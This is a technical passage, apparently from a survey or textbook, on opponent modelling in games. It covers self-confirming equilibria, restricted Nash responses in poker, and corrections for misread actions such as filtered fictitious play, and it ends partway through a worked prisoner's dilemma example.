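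The bound for repeated games requires the model to be accurate in every situation, but the likelihood depends only on situations that occur. A learner may therefore hold a false belief about a situation and never test it, because its own behaviour prevents that situation from occurring.

Suppose a learner believes its partner always defects, but the partner is playing tit-for-tat. The learner's best response to its model is to defect in every round. The partner surprises it by cooperating in the first round, then defects in every later round, as the model predicts. These later rounds seem to confirm the model, and the learner misses the gains from cooperation. After the first round, the model is wrong only about what the partner does after the learner cooperates, and the learner doesn't discover this because it never cooperates.

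*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines a state in which each player best-responds to its beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens when the game is played but may be wrong about what would happen if players acted differently. Every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming, but false beliefs can also support outcomes that no Nash equilibrium produces.

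Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999) discuss a three-player example in *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. Players 1 and 2 can each continue or quit, and if either quits, player 3 chooses left or right without knowing which of them it was. Player 1 continues because it expects player 3 to go right, and player 2 continues because it expects player 3 to go left. Neither quits, so they never discover that they disagree. In a Nash equilibrium both would have to predict player 3 correctly, and one of them would then gain by quitting.

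Knowing the other agents' payoffs can rule out some of these mistakes. If players 1 and 2 know that player 3 prefers to go right whoever quits, they must both expect player 3 to go right, so player 2 quits. But if player 3's preference depends on who quit, players 1 and 2 can still disagree about what player 3 would do, even if they know all the payoffs. A learner can instead test its model by experimenting. For example, a learner that has been defecting against the supposed unconditional defector could cooperate for two rounds, which would lose it 1.9 points if its belief is right.

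In *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) call such beliefs "superstitions" and find the same problem in macroeconomics. According to the Lucas critique, data gathered under one government policy may not predict how people would behave under another.

Missing observations can also break up a bad equilibrium. Kim, Choi and Baek (2021), in *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a newcomer who watches a population that shares one policy, infers that policy and chooses a reply. The 16 possible policies are deterministic rules that depend only on the previous round, but players occasionally carry out the wrong action. Each player receives 1 − *c* when both cooperate, where *c* is the cost of cooperating, and 0 when both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator receives −*c* and the defector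 receives 1.

If the newcomer sees too few slips, it cannot distinguish unconditional defectors from players of two other policies that also settle into mutual defection, because the three policies differ only in how they react to rare acts of cooperation. When the newcomer gives them equal probability and *c* is below 16/33, its best choice is win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move if the other player cooperated and changes it otherwise. This choice is a mistake against real unconditional defectors, because the newcomer alternates between cooperating and defecting and loses *c*/2 a round. But Kim and colleagues argue that such mistakes can move a whole population from defection to cooperation.

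The same uncertainty can undermine cooperation. Win-stay, lose-shift is the best response to itself whenever *c* is below 1/2, but a newcomer that cannot distinguish it from two other cooperative policies will choose it only when *c* is below 2/9. At *c* = 0.3, the newcomer picks a policy that cooperates only after mutual defection, and earns about 0.57 a round rather than the 0.70 it could have earned.

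### When the best response can itself be exploited

Even a model that fits all past play may fail if the other agent changes its policy. A learner that always plays paper against a rock-heavy opponent will lose every round once the opponent switches to scissors. A policy's exploitability measures this risk in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. It is the value of the game, which equilibrium play guarantees, minus what the policy earns against the opponent that hurts it most. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium mixture has an exploitability of 0, and always playing paper has an exploitability of 1.

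In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) measured how poorly a best response to one opponent performs against others. They modelled seven programs for two-player limit Texas Hold'em by counting each program's actions in a simplified version of the game, typically over five million hands. They then computed a best response to each model and played it against all seven programs and a near-equilibrium one. Results are in millibets (thousandths of a small bet) per hand, and a player who always folds loses 750 millibets per hand.

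Each best response beat the program it was built to beat, but most of the responses lost to most of the other programs. The response to a weak program called A60 won 2,170 from A60 and lost to all seven other programs, by between 305 and 701. Two of the programs differed only in how long the same algorithm had run, yet a response built for one won about 30% less from the other than the response built for that other program did.

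To limit such losses, Johanson and colleagues proposed the restricted Nash response. The learner assumes that, with probability *p*, the opponent follows the model for the whole hand, and that otherwise it plays whatever hurts the learner most. The learner then finds an equilibrium of this altered game and plays its own side. The result is ordinary equilibrium play when *p* is 0 and a best response to the model when *p* is 1.

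No policy that is at least as safe as the restricted response earns more against the model. Let σ be the restricted response, η its exploitability and *v* the value of the game. In the altered game, σ earns *p*·u(σ, π̂) + (1 − *p*)(*v* − η), because the free part of the opponent minimizes σ's payoff. Any policy σ′ with exploitability of at most η earns at least *p*·u(σ′, π̂) + (1 − *p*)(*v* − η) against the same opponent. Since σ is a best response in the altered game, u(σ, π̂) must be at least as large as u(σ′, π̂).

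For a rock-paper-scissors model of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, the calculation gives three possible responses:

| Value of *p* | Learner's policy | Average payoff if the model is right | Worst-case payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5/9 | Each move one third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 5/9 and 5/6 | Rock one third, paper two thirds | 0.27 | −0.33 |
| Above 5/6 | Always paper | 0.40 | −1 |

The middle policy achieves two thirds of the gain with one third of the risk. A learner that instead randomized between equilibrium play and always playing paper, with the probabilities set to give the same worst case, would gain only 0.13. Against the misjudged first opponent in the earlier example, a restricted response with *p* = 0.9 is the equilibrium. It earns 0, compared with −0.10 for scissors and 0.10 for paper.

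In the poker experiment, Johanson and colleagues chose *p* so that each response had an exploitability of about 100. The averages below cover all eight programs, including the target.

| Program modelled | Near-equilibrium play against it | Best response against it | Best response, average | Restricted response against it | Restricted response, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
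| PsOpti6 | 123 | 330 | −14 | 234 | 57 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1239 | 70 | 106 | 3 | 111 | 59 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |
| S2298 | 17 | 33 | 2 | 31 | 54 |

Hedging cut the winnings from A60 by nearly three quarters but made very little difference against the last three programs. The near-equilibrium program averaged 56 overall, more than three of the seven restricted responses did, so a learner that has little idea which opponent it faces may do as well to ignore its models. Adapting during play can make the models worth using. When Johanson and colleagues let an algorithm choose among four restricted responses during 1,000-hand matches, it won more from two competition programs than the near-equilibrium program did, even though none of the models described those opponents. The same algorithm did poorly when choosing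 among full best responses.

### Trusting the model only where there are data

The proof above concerns winnings against the model, not against the real opponent. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, tested the difference on an overly aggressive poker program that a perfect counter-policy could beat by 28 millibets a game. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising *p* made the restricted response more exploitable and less profitable against the real program.

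Records of the program playing against itself were useless, even when they covered a million games. They left out situations that the program avoided, and in those situations the model predicted by default that the program would call. Useful data came from games against a crude player that never folded and called or raised at random, which forced the program into a wider range of situations.

The remedy, the data biased response, replaces the single *p* with a separate level of trust in the model for each situation. In one version, trust rises in proportion to the number of observations, up to a maximum at ten. Where there are no data, the learner assumes worst-case play by the opponent. With only 100 or 1,000 observed games, the gains were very small, but the added exploitability was usually marginal too. Records of self-play also became useful, though less so than games against the random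 player. A version that trusted the model fully after a single observation still went wrong, so gaps in the data were only part of the problem.

Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, object that the restricted Nash response is "excessively conservative". They argue that a learner that is fairly confident in its model should prepare for opponents who deviate slightly from the model, rather than for one with a perfect counter-policy. Let *M* be the largest absolute payoff and *N* the number of actions. They prove that if every modelled probability is within η/(*MN*) of the truth, the payoff of any response against the real opponent differs from its payoff against the model by at most η. In the first rock-paper-scissors example, scissors had a predicted payoff of 0.04 and an actual payoff of −0.10. The gap of 0.14 is within the bound of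 0.21 for probability errors of 0.07.

The objection is strongest for a small game and an opponent with a fixed policy. In a game with several decisions, *N* must be the number of complete plans, which grows exponentially with the number of situations, so meeting the criterion requires extreme accuracy. Ganzfried and Sun acknowledge that an opponent may deliberately play one way at first and then exploit the learner's response. Such an opponent has no reason to stay close to the model.

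### Limiting the risk during play

A learner can also track how much it has gained from the opponent's mistakes and never risk more than that. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes this method, which Ganzfried and Sandholm developed. The method cannot get started in rock-paper-scissors, because equilibrium play there gains nothing from the opponent's mistakes.

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, set a fixed limit on their program's exploitability. The program treats an opponent's deviation from equilibrium as real only when a statistical test supports it, and then builds a cautious model and a restricted response. Before playing the response, it computes the response's exact exploitability and rejects any response that exceeds the limit. An error in the model can therefore reduce the program's winnings but cannot raise its expected loss above the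 limit.

Li and Huang tested the program in Leduc hold'em, a very small poker game, against 24 flawed opponents for 800 hands each. With a limit of 0.15 chips a hand, it was winning an average of 0.209 by the end. A learner that used the same kind of model but played a full best response half the time won 0.227 but had an exploitability of up to 2.04. When an adaptive opponent recomputed its best response every time the program changed policy, a version without the limit lost 1.79 a hand, while the expected loss with the limit never exceeded 0.063.

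Playing this safely gave up most of the possible winnings, since a best response to the opponents' true policies would have won 1.169. Much of the shortfall comes from waiting for evidence. Confirming that an opponent takes some action 28% of the time instead of 10% requires about a thousand observations, but 800 hands supply only tens for each type of situation. Of 12 opponents with small, widely spread errors, the program acted against one within 800 hands and seven within 5,000. The exploitability check also requires searching the whole game, which is feasible only in small games.

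When a player folds, their cards stay hidden, and observing more hands does not fill that gap in the record. In *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, Guo (2026) calculates how often a learner can force a revealing showdown while keeping its worst-case loss within a limit.

Other researchers accept weaker guarantees. Because practical programs are already somewhat exploitable, *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) requires only that adapting to an opponent not make them more so. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker agent against a varied pool of weak opponents and gave it a memory of earlier hands. The agent learned to exploit weak play, including by kinds of opponents absent from its training, and did no worse against equilibrium players. These results are good evidence about the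 opponents tested, but they don't limit how much an adversary designed to beat the agent could win.

Outside two-player zero-sum games, playing an equilibrium strategy does not guarantee the equilibrium payoff, so these methods lose their safe default. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) proposes a version for several players in which the learner gives each opponent its own probability of following the model and assumes that the opponent otherwise best-responds. Damer and Gini developed a method for two-player games that weighs the learner's confidence in its prediction against a chosen safety margin.

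### Models that lean towards cooperation

With a partner that shares the learner's goals, assuming the worst can prevent the two from ever coordinating. Tian, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *A Regularized Opponent Model with Maximum Entropy Objective*, therefore bias the model the other way, towards what the partner would do if it were playing its part in the best joint outcome. In a one-round game, their method chooses the opponent model ρ and the learner's policy σ to maximise

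$$\mathbb{E}\big[R + H(\sigma)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, P)$$

Here *R* is the shared reward, *H* is an entropy term that favours varied behaviour, and *P* is the partner's observed action frequencies. The first part shifts the model towards actions that could earn a high reward, while the KL penalty discourages it from departing from what the partner has done.

One test used the climbing game, in which both players receive the same payoff (apart from a small difference when both choose C). The learner picks the row and the partner the column:

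| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Both players do best by choosing A, but a player who chooses A loses heavily if the other chooses B. Against a partner who still picks at random, A averages −6.3 and C averages 1.7. Two learners that respond to accurate frequencies of each other's choices will therefore tend to settle on C, and neither will give the other a reason to try A. When both agents used the biased model, they reached the best outcome more reliably than with the existing methods Tian and colleagues tested. Each agent's model predicted A before the other agent had fully adopted it, which encouraged both to choose it.

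The method also succeeded in a game with continuous actions, where agents started near a peak worth 0 and had to find a distant one worth 10. MADDPG and a learner with a conventionally fitted opponent model stayed at the lower peak.

This optimism lowers the learner's score if the partner is not moving towards the best outcome. For one round of the climbing game with a partner who picks at random, the formula gives a model in which the partner plays A with 97% probability. The learner then plays A and scores, on average, 8 points less than it would by playing C. The penalty does little to restrain the model because rewards and KL divergence are on different scales, and a payoff of 11 easily outweighs the penalty. Tian and colleagues prove that their basic algorithm converges to the optimum of the formula above, which need not be the optimum of the game. They tested it only with agents that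 all used the same method.

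## What misread actions do to the model and to learning

Suppose a partner cooperates with probability *p*, and the learner misreads each of its actions with probability ε. The learner records a cooperation either when the partner cooperated and the learner read the move correctly, or when the partner defected and the learner misread it. As the record grows, the recorded frequency of cooperation tends to

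$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

For *p* = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the expected frequency of the action in the record is 0.82. Maximum likelihood fits the recorded actions, so its estimate also tends to 0.82. After 10,000 rounds the standard error is about 0.004, which puts the estimate about twenty standard errors below the true value of 0.9.

The same formula describes a partner with a trembling hand, but this partner actually cooperates 82% of the time, so the fitted model is right for that partner.

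Subtracting one half from each side gives *q* − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(*p* − ½), so equal error rates make every policy look more random than it is. Unequal error rates pull the estimate towards a point other than ½. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studies this in AI evaluation, where one language model grades another's answers. A judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones pulls every score towards 75%, raising the scores of systems below that level and lowering those of systems above it.

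Unequal errors can also change which action appears to be the best response. Suppose the earlier rock-paper-scissors opponent plays rock with probability 0.40 and paper and scissors with probability 0.30 each, and the learner mistakes a fifth of the rocks for paper. The recorded frequencies then approach 0.32 for rock, 0.38 for paper and 0.30 for scissors. The best response to those frequencies is scissors, which loses an average of 0.10 a round against the real opponent, while paper would win 0.10.

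### Correcting for a known misreading rate

A learner that knows ε can solve the formula for *p* and put in the recorded frequency:

$$\hat p = \frac{\hat q - \varepsilon}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

A recorded 0.82 becomes 0.72/0.8 = 0.9. Epidemiologists use a more general version, the Rogan–Gladen estimator of 1978, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, review its derivation and its price. Dividing by 1 − 2ε magnifies the sampling error along with the signal, which multiplies the variance by 1/(1 − 2ε)². Recorded frequencies nearer to one half also vary more to begin with. The last column below combines the two effects for a partner that cooperates 90% of the time:

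| Misreading rate | Recorded frequency | Variance multiplied by | Observations needed for a standard error of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.10 | 0.82 | 1.6 | 256 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 4 | 933 |
| 0.40 | 0.58 | 25 | 6,767 |
| 0.45 | 0.54 | 100 | 27,600 |

At ε = 0.5 the record has the same distribution whatever the partner does, so no correction exists. Above 0.5 the formula works again, because a learner that knows it misreads 90% of actions can reverse every reading and then misread only 10%.

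With very few observations, the uncorrected estimate can be more accurate. When *p* = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the correction lowers the mean squared error only if there are at least 13 observations. If the partner cooperates exactly half the time, the uncorrected estimate is already unbiased, so the correction only adds variance.

With more than two actions, the error rates form a matrix *C*, whose entry *C*ᵢⱼ is the probability that the learner records action *i* when the other agent took action *j*. The recorded frequencies tend to *Cp*, where *p* is now the list of true probabilities, and the correction is

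$$\hat p = C^{-1} \hat q$$

This requires *C* to have an inverse. If there are *K* actions and every wrong reading is equally likely, the correction for each action reduces to

$$\hat p_i = \frac{\hat q_i - \varepsilon/(K-1)}{1 - K\varepsilon/(K-1)}$$

Pinzón, ElSalamouny and colleagues (2026) analyse this kind of noise in *Estimating the True Distribution of Data Collected with Randomized Response*. In their setting, each user's device deliberately reports a random answer some of the time instead of the true one, so that the company collecting the data learns how common each answer is without being sure of any individual's answer.

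The corrected figures can fall below zero. Pinzón and colleagues point out that this happens about half the time when an action's true probability is zero, however large the sample. Suppose that ε = 0.2 in rock-paper-scissors and the recorded frequencies are 0.60, 0.34 and 0.06. The correction gives 0.714, 0.343 and −0.057. Setting the negative entry to zero and rescaling the others gives 0.676 and 0.324, while moving to the nearest valid set of probabilities gives 0.686 and 0.314. The exact maximum likelihood estimate, for which Pinzón and colleagues give a fast algorithm, is 0.678 and 0.322. In their experiments, which of the two quick repairs was more accurate depended on how concentrated the true distribution was, and the accuracy of maximum likelihood was always between theirs.

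If the rows of the learner's table depend on the partner's previous move, misreading that move can also put an observation in the wrong row. A partner playing win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move whenever the learner cooperated. Suppose the learner picks its own moves by coin flip, which makes the partner cooperate half the time, and ε = 0.1. In 10% of the rounds that the learner records as "both cooperated", the partner had actually defected, and it will defect again. The partner therefore cooperates after 90% of these rounds, and misreadings of its next move lower the recorded rate to 82%. The simple correction brings the estimate back to 90%, but the true rate after mutual cooperation is 100%.

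To repair both errors, the learner can treat the true actions as hidden data. The standard method, expectation-maximisation (EM), uses the current model to compute the probability of each hidden history, refits the model to the histories weighted by those probabilities, and repeats. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (Shahryari and Doshi, 2017) applies EM to a learner that must slip past a patrolling robot. The learner sees only part of the patrol route, so it also listens to the robot's movements, and the algorithm averages over the positions and actions that could have produced the sounds.

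### Where the misreading rate comes from

All these corrections need error rates, and estimating those rates adds uncertainty. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance comes from the test's false-positive rate, which was estimated from only 32 uninfected people in a separate study. Lee and colleagues find a similar problem with their AI judge. At a raw score of 30%, getting a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points requires about 200 answers that humans have also graded, even if the judge grades an unlimited number.

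A small mistake about ε matters most when ε is large. If the learner overestimates ε by 0.02 for the 90% cooperator, the corrected estimate of the cooperation rate is 0.92 when the true ε is 0.10, but 1.00 when it is 0.40. Error rates measured on one agent also may not apply to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using the same correction for two AI systems that a judge misreads at different rates can rank the worse system higher.

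Without outside information, the learner cannot in general separate misreading from real randomness in the policy. A recorded frequency of 0.82 fits a partner with *p* = 0.9 if ε = 0.1, a partner that always cooperates if ε = 0.18, and a partner with *p* = 0.82 if the learner never errs. All three explanations assign the same likelihood to any given record of these actions, so a longer record does not help to distinguish them. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) gives an example with unequal errors. A recorded frequency of 0.7 can come from an action that is certain but misread 30% of the time, or from an action with probability 0.7 that the observer misses 10% of the time and wrongly reports in 23.3% of the other cases.

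The record does set an upper limit on ε. If ε is below one half, a recorded cooperation frequency of 0.82 means ε can be at most 0.18, because a higher rate would require the partner to cooperate more than 100% of the time. When ε is the same in every situation, the most predictable situation gives the tightest limit, so a single row with a recorded frequency of 0.97 limits ε to at most 0.03 for the whole table.

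If there are two actions and both are misread at the same rate, below one half, the learner can tell which is likelier, because the action recorded more often is also the one taken more often. If the error rates differ, the learner cannot tell from the recorded majority. A recorded cooperation rate of 45% may be accurate, or the partner may cooperate 56% of the time while the learner mistakes a fifth of its cooperations for defections. Bakshi and Maity (2023) prove a general result for classifiers in *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates*, and it applies directly here. Even a learner that knows how often each action occurs overall cannot determine the likeliest action in each situation, unless there are only two actions and they are equally common overall.

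Liu and colleagues describe two solutions. The first is to find cases where the true action is certain, which they call anchor points. In a game, these might be turns when the rules allow only one move, or rounds whose payoff reveals what the partner did. The learner's error rate in these cases estimates ε, provided it misreads other actions equally often.

The alternative is to observe the same action several times with independent errors, for example through separate cameras. If both actions are misread at the same rate ε, two readings are enough, because they disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε), whatever the policy. For ε = 0.1, that is 18% of the time. If the two actions have different error rates, the learner must estimate three unknowns, the policy and the two rates. Two readings give only two independent frequencies (how often both show cooperation and how often they disagree), while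 three readings give three. Liu and colleagues prove that three readings are necessary and sufficient for any number of actions, as long as the readings are informative. The rates are identified only up to a relabelling of the actions, but a learner that reads actions correctly more often than not can settle the labels. Three cameras looking through the same fog would not meet the independence condition, because their errors would tend to coincide.

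In image recognition, very similar pictures usually share a true label, so their labels can substitute for repeated readings of one picture. This works much less well for policies, because a partner that randomises can act differently in two identical situations.

### How misreading stops agents from coordinating

So far, the partner's policy has been fixed. When several agents learn at once, an agent with a distorted model acts differently, which changes what the others have to learn. Chapman, Williamson and Jennings (2012) examine this in potential games in *Filtered Fictitious Play for Perturbed Observation Potential Games and Decentralised POMDPs*. In a potential game, whenever one agent alone changes its action, a single function of everyone's actions rises or falls by exactly as much as that agent's payoff. Engineers use potential games to design teams because they can make this function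 equal to the team's goal. With accurate observations, fictitious play converges to an equilibrium in these games.

The example in the paper has two drones watching a target. The best arrangement puts one drone above the target and the other in a secondary position. If both go above, they collide. The learner's payoff comes first:

| | Other stays away | Other goes above |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner stays away** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
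| **Learner goes above** | 1, 0 | −4, −4 |

(The printed table gives the payoff of 1 to the drone that stays away, which does not fit the paper's calculations.) If the learner believes the other drone stays away with probability *s*, its expected payoff from going above is *s* − 4(1 − *s*) = 5*s* − 4. The payoff for staying away is 0, so going above is better only if *s* is more than 0.8.

Each drone now misreads the other's position a quarter of the time and treats its counts as accurate. Chapman and colleagues assume that the drones know the payoff table but cannot work out from their own payoffs what the other did. Even if the other drone always stays away, the learner records it as staying away in only 75% of rounds, so going above appears to be worth 5 × 0.75 − 4 = −0.25. The recorded frequency may exceed the break-even point of 0.8 by luck early on, but the chance of that is about one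 in ten after 100 rounds and one in ten thousand after 1,000. In the long run neither drone ever goes above, and both earn 0, although either could earn 1 by moving. At ε = 0.1 the recorded frequency would be 90%, and the drones could still settle into one of the good arrangements.

The general result concerns strict equilibria, in which every agent would lose by changing its action. With *N* agents, each agent observes *N* − 1 others and reads all of them correctly with probability (1 − ε)^(*N*−1). An equilibrium survives only if each agent's action is still a best reply when the agent believes, with that probability, that the others are playing their equilibrium actions. The proof by Chapman and colleagues supports this condition, but the inequality in the printed theorem is reversed. For the two drones, the condition is 1 − ε ≥ 0.8, so ε can be at most 0.2. In a team of ten, an equilibrium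 that needs the same 80% confidence in everyone else breaks down once ε exceeds about 2.5%.

Noise can remove a good equilibrium and leave a bad one in place. Suppose two robots earn 10 each for pushing a large box together, a robot that tries it alone earns nothing, and a robot can always earn 7 by pushing a small box. The large box is worth trying only if the other robot joins in with probability above 0.7. With a misreading rate of ε = 0.35, a robot whose partner always goes for the large box records that action only 65% of the time, so it switches to a small box. Two robots pushing small boxes have no reason to change, because each records the other going for the large box only 35% of the time.

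Noise in payoffs is less harmful than misread actions. In *On the robustness of learning in games with stochastically perturbed payoff observations*, Bravo and Mertikopoulos (2014) prove that strict equilibria remain stable and attracting when agents learn from noisy measurements of their payoffs. Errors that average zero don't change an action's average payoff. Misread actions, however, bias the observed frequencies of actions, and more observations don't remove that bias.

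### Two ways to repair fictitious play

Agents that know their error rates can apply the matrix correction before they respond. Nguyen, Alpcan and Başar (2010), in *Security Games with Decision and Observation Errors*, analyse this for an attacker and a defender of a computer network who observe each other's moves through unreliable channels. Each player counts the moves it observes, multiplies the counts by the inverse of the error matrix and chooses a slightly randomised best response. The players reach the equilibrium of the game without noise if the matrix is correct, but an incorrect matrix leads them to the equilibrium of a different game, whose payoffs include the leftover error. The convergence proof covers games with two actions per player and applies to the average path of play, not to every individual run.

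In the drone game, a rough correction is often good enough. If the true misreading rate is 0.25 and the other drone always stays away, the learner goes above for any assumed rate between about 0.08 and 0.25. But too strong a correction can cause losses. If the true rate is still 0.25 but the other drone stays away only 70% of the time, a learner that assumes a rate of 0.35 estimates that the drone stays away 83% of the time, goes above and loses 0.5 a round on average.

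Nguyen, Alpcan and Başar treat execution errors separately. A player doesn't need to correct for its opponent's slips, but it can allow for its own in advance. If it slips 10% of the time and wants to take an action in 82% of rounds, it should aim to take it in 90%. Even if it aims for the action every round, it will take it in only 90% of them.

Chapman and colleagues take another route, which they call filtered fictitious play. Each reading adds a fractional count for every action that might have produced it:

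1. The learner starts with an estimate that gives every action some probability.
2. When it reads an action, it applies Bayes' rule, using its current estimate as the prior and the known error rates, to find the probability of each true action.
3. It moves its estimate part of the way towards those probabilities, by a step that shrinks as rounds accumulate.
4. It plays a best response to the new estimate.

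Suppose that ε = 0.25 and the learner currently thinks that the other drone stays away with probability 0.8. If it then seems to see that drone above the target, the probability that the drone really stayed away is

$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.8}{0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.2} = 0.57$$

The filter counts this sighting as 0.57 of "away" and 0.43 of "above", whereas ordinary fictitious play would count it as a full observation of "above". A sighting of the drone in the secondary position counts as 0.92 of "away". If the drone always stays away, sightings in the secondary position are three times as common as the other kind, and the average filtered count for "away" is 0.835. This is higher than the current estimate of 0.8, so the estimate tends to rise towards the truth.

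The same calculation works for any estimate σ. Let *m* = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ be the recorded frequency that the learner would expect if σ were right, and let *q* be the frequency that it actually records in the long run. The average gap between the filtered count and the current estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma(1-\sigma)(1-2\varepsilon)}{m(1-m)}\,(q - m)$$

For ε below one half, this expression is positive when the learner records the action more often than it expects and negative when less often. It is zero when *m* = *q*, or equivalently when σ = (*q* − ε)/(1 − 2ε). The filter therefore moves toward the same estimate as the direct correction, and it never produces a negative probability. The expression is also zero when σ is exactly 0 or 1, so the first estimate must lie strictly between them.

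Other fields discovered the same procedure. ElSalamouny and Palamidessi (2025), in *On the Consistency and Performance of the Iterative Bayesian Update*, examine a version that repeats the Bayes step on the whole record until the estimate stops changing, which gives the maximum likelihood estimate. They prove that this estimate converges to the truth as data accumulate, under conditions that include the one described above, that no two true distributions produce the same recorded frequencies. The version that handles one reading at a time has the same form as an algorithm studied in *Stochastic Approximation and Newton's Estimate of a Mixing Distribution* (Martin and Ghosh, 2008). Martin and Ghosh prove that the algorithm converges when the list of possible causes is finite, but they also find it much less accurate than rival methods when some true probabilities are zero.

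That weakness matters here because an agent in a strict equilibrium always takes the same action, so its other actions have probability zero. As σ approaches 1, its average movement shrinks with the square of the remaining distance. If steps shrink as 1/*t* and ε = 0.25, the formula above gives about a hundred rounds for σ to climb from 0.5 to 0.8, and about a hundred million to climb from 0.5 to 0.95. Steps that shrink as 1/*t*^0.7 would shorten the longer climb to about 500 rounds but make the estimate jumpier. Chapman and colleagues likewise recommend giving recent readings more weight when speed matters.

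Their convergence theorem has the same form as the one for ordinary fictitious play, with the filter's remaining error in place of ε. If the agents know the error rates, they can converge to a strict equilibrium wherever ordinary fictitious play would do so without noise. The result does not extend to equilibria in which agents randomise.

### How much filtering helped in the experiments

In the drone game, ordinary fictitious play reached an equilibrium in more than 96% of runs at low noise, but its success rate fell quickly to zero once ε reached 0.2, as the theory predicts. Filtered fictitious play kept converging until ε reached about 0.4. Across all noise levels tested, filtered play converged in 82% of runs and ordinary play in 41%. These averages mainly reflect the noise level at which each method stops working. A method that always converged below 0.4 and never above it would average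 80% over a range from 0 to 0.5.

Chapman and colleagues attribute the failure at 0.4 to the lack of information in the observations, but the cut-off must also depend on the step sizes and the length of the runs. Some information remains at that level. A drone that always stays away is recorded as doing so 60% of the time, compared with 56% for one that stays away 80% of the time, and with 2,400 observations these frequencies are four standard errors apart. With steps of 1/*t*, however, the filter would need about a trillion rounds to climb from 0.5 to 0.8.

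In the second, harder test, two robots push boxes across a grid. Each can push a small box to the goal alone for a small reward, but the largest reward comes from pushing a large box together. The robots lose points for delays and collisions. The game has 100 states, and a robot can see its partner only when the two are close together. Both robots know the rewards and how actions change the state, so a robot that misreads its partner's move also loses track of the state they are in.

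Each robot kept a separate estimate of its partner's policy for each state and searched a few steps ahead. In the search, it sometimes optimistically assumed that its partner would do whatever was best for the robot itself, but it relied on this assumption less as it learned. The robots stopped converging at a misreading rate of about 0.15 with ordinary counts and about 0.35 with filtered counts.

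Both cut-offs are lower than in the drone game because errors compound over a sequence of moves. At ε = 0.15, a robot reads five moves in a row correctly only 44% of the time. Averaged over the noise levels, the filtered version also earned about twice as much as a leading planning program of the time, which matched it only when there was very little noise. That comparison is less informative than the one with ordinary counts, because Chapman and colleagues kept the planner's search effort at its published setting. More noise probably required more search, which would have made the planner much slower.

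### When random deviations help the observer

Noise in the other agent's actions, rather than in the learner's observations, can make that agent's policy easier to identify. Two tit-for-tat players who both begin by cooperating will keep cooperating, so an observer learns how they respond to defection only if one of them defects by mistake.

Nay and Gilligan (2016), in *Data-Driven Dynamic Decision Models*, measured this effect in about 17 million simulated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player followed either tit-for-tat or grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. In every round, a player took the opposite of its intended action with a fixed probability, which ranged from 0 to 0.5 across the simulations. The observer saw every action correctly. A search program looked for the simple deterministic rule that best predicted one player's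 moves over 4,000 rounds. Nay and Gilligan then compared that rule with the player's true rule on the six entries that the data could in principle reveal.

With no deviations, most of the fitted rules had at least two wrong entries. With deviation rates between 0.025 and 0.325, every fitted rule was exactly right. Above 0.325 the errors rose quickly, since a player that deviates half the time is choosing at random. When only the opponent deviated, the program found the rule of the player under study at every deviation rate above 0.025. The opponent's deviations alone created enough different situations to reveal the rule, but frequent deviations by the player under study obscured it.

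The same program, applied to 108,305 decisions by people playing for money, produced a rule of cooperating only after a round in which both players cooperated. It predicted 82% of a separate set of decisions, compared with 77% for tit-for-tat and 72% for grim trigger. The rule lets a defecting player return to cooperation after a round of mutual cooperation, but a player who followed it strictly would never return, because mutual cooperation can't happen while that player is defecting. People strayed from the rule often enough for the data to show what they did next.

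A learner can vary its own play instead of waiting for slips. Nguyen, Seo and Wang prove that if the opponent's policy is fixed and the learner explores enough, one of their fitting methods converges to a model that is observationally equivalent to the real policy. This means that the learner could not tell the two apart from anything it can observe.

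## Telling accidents from intentions in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

A learner that misreads a tit-for-tat partner may give up on cooperation even though the partner never defects first. Suppose the learner knows its own moves, misreads each of the partner's moves with probability ε, and does not learn the partner's actual moves from its payoffs. Misreading pulls the recorded frequencies towards one half, so in the fitted model the partner cooperates with probability 1 − ε after the learner cooperates and ε after the learner defects, instead of the true probabilities of 1 and 0.

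The learner can then work out what each plan should earn per round on average:

- Always cooperating should earn 3(1 − ε), or 3 − 3ε.
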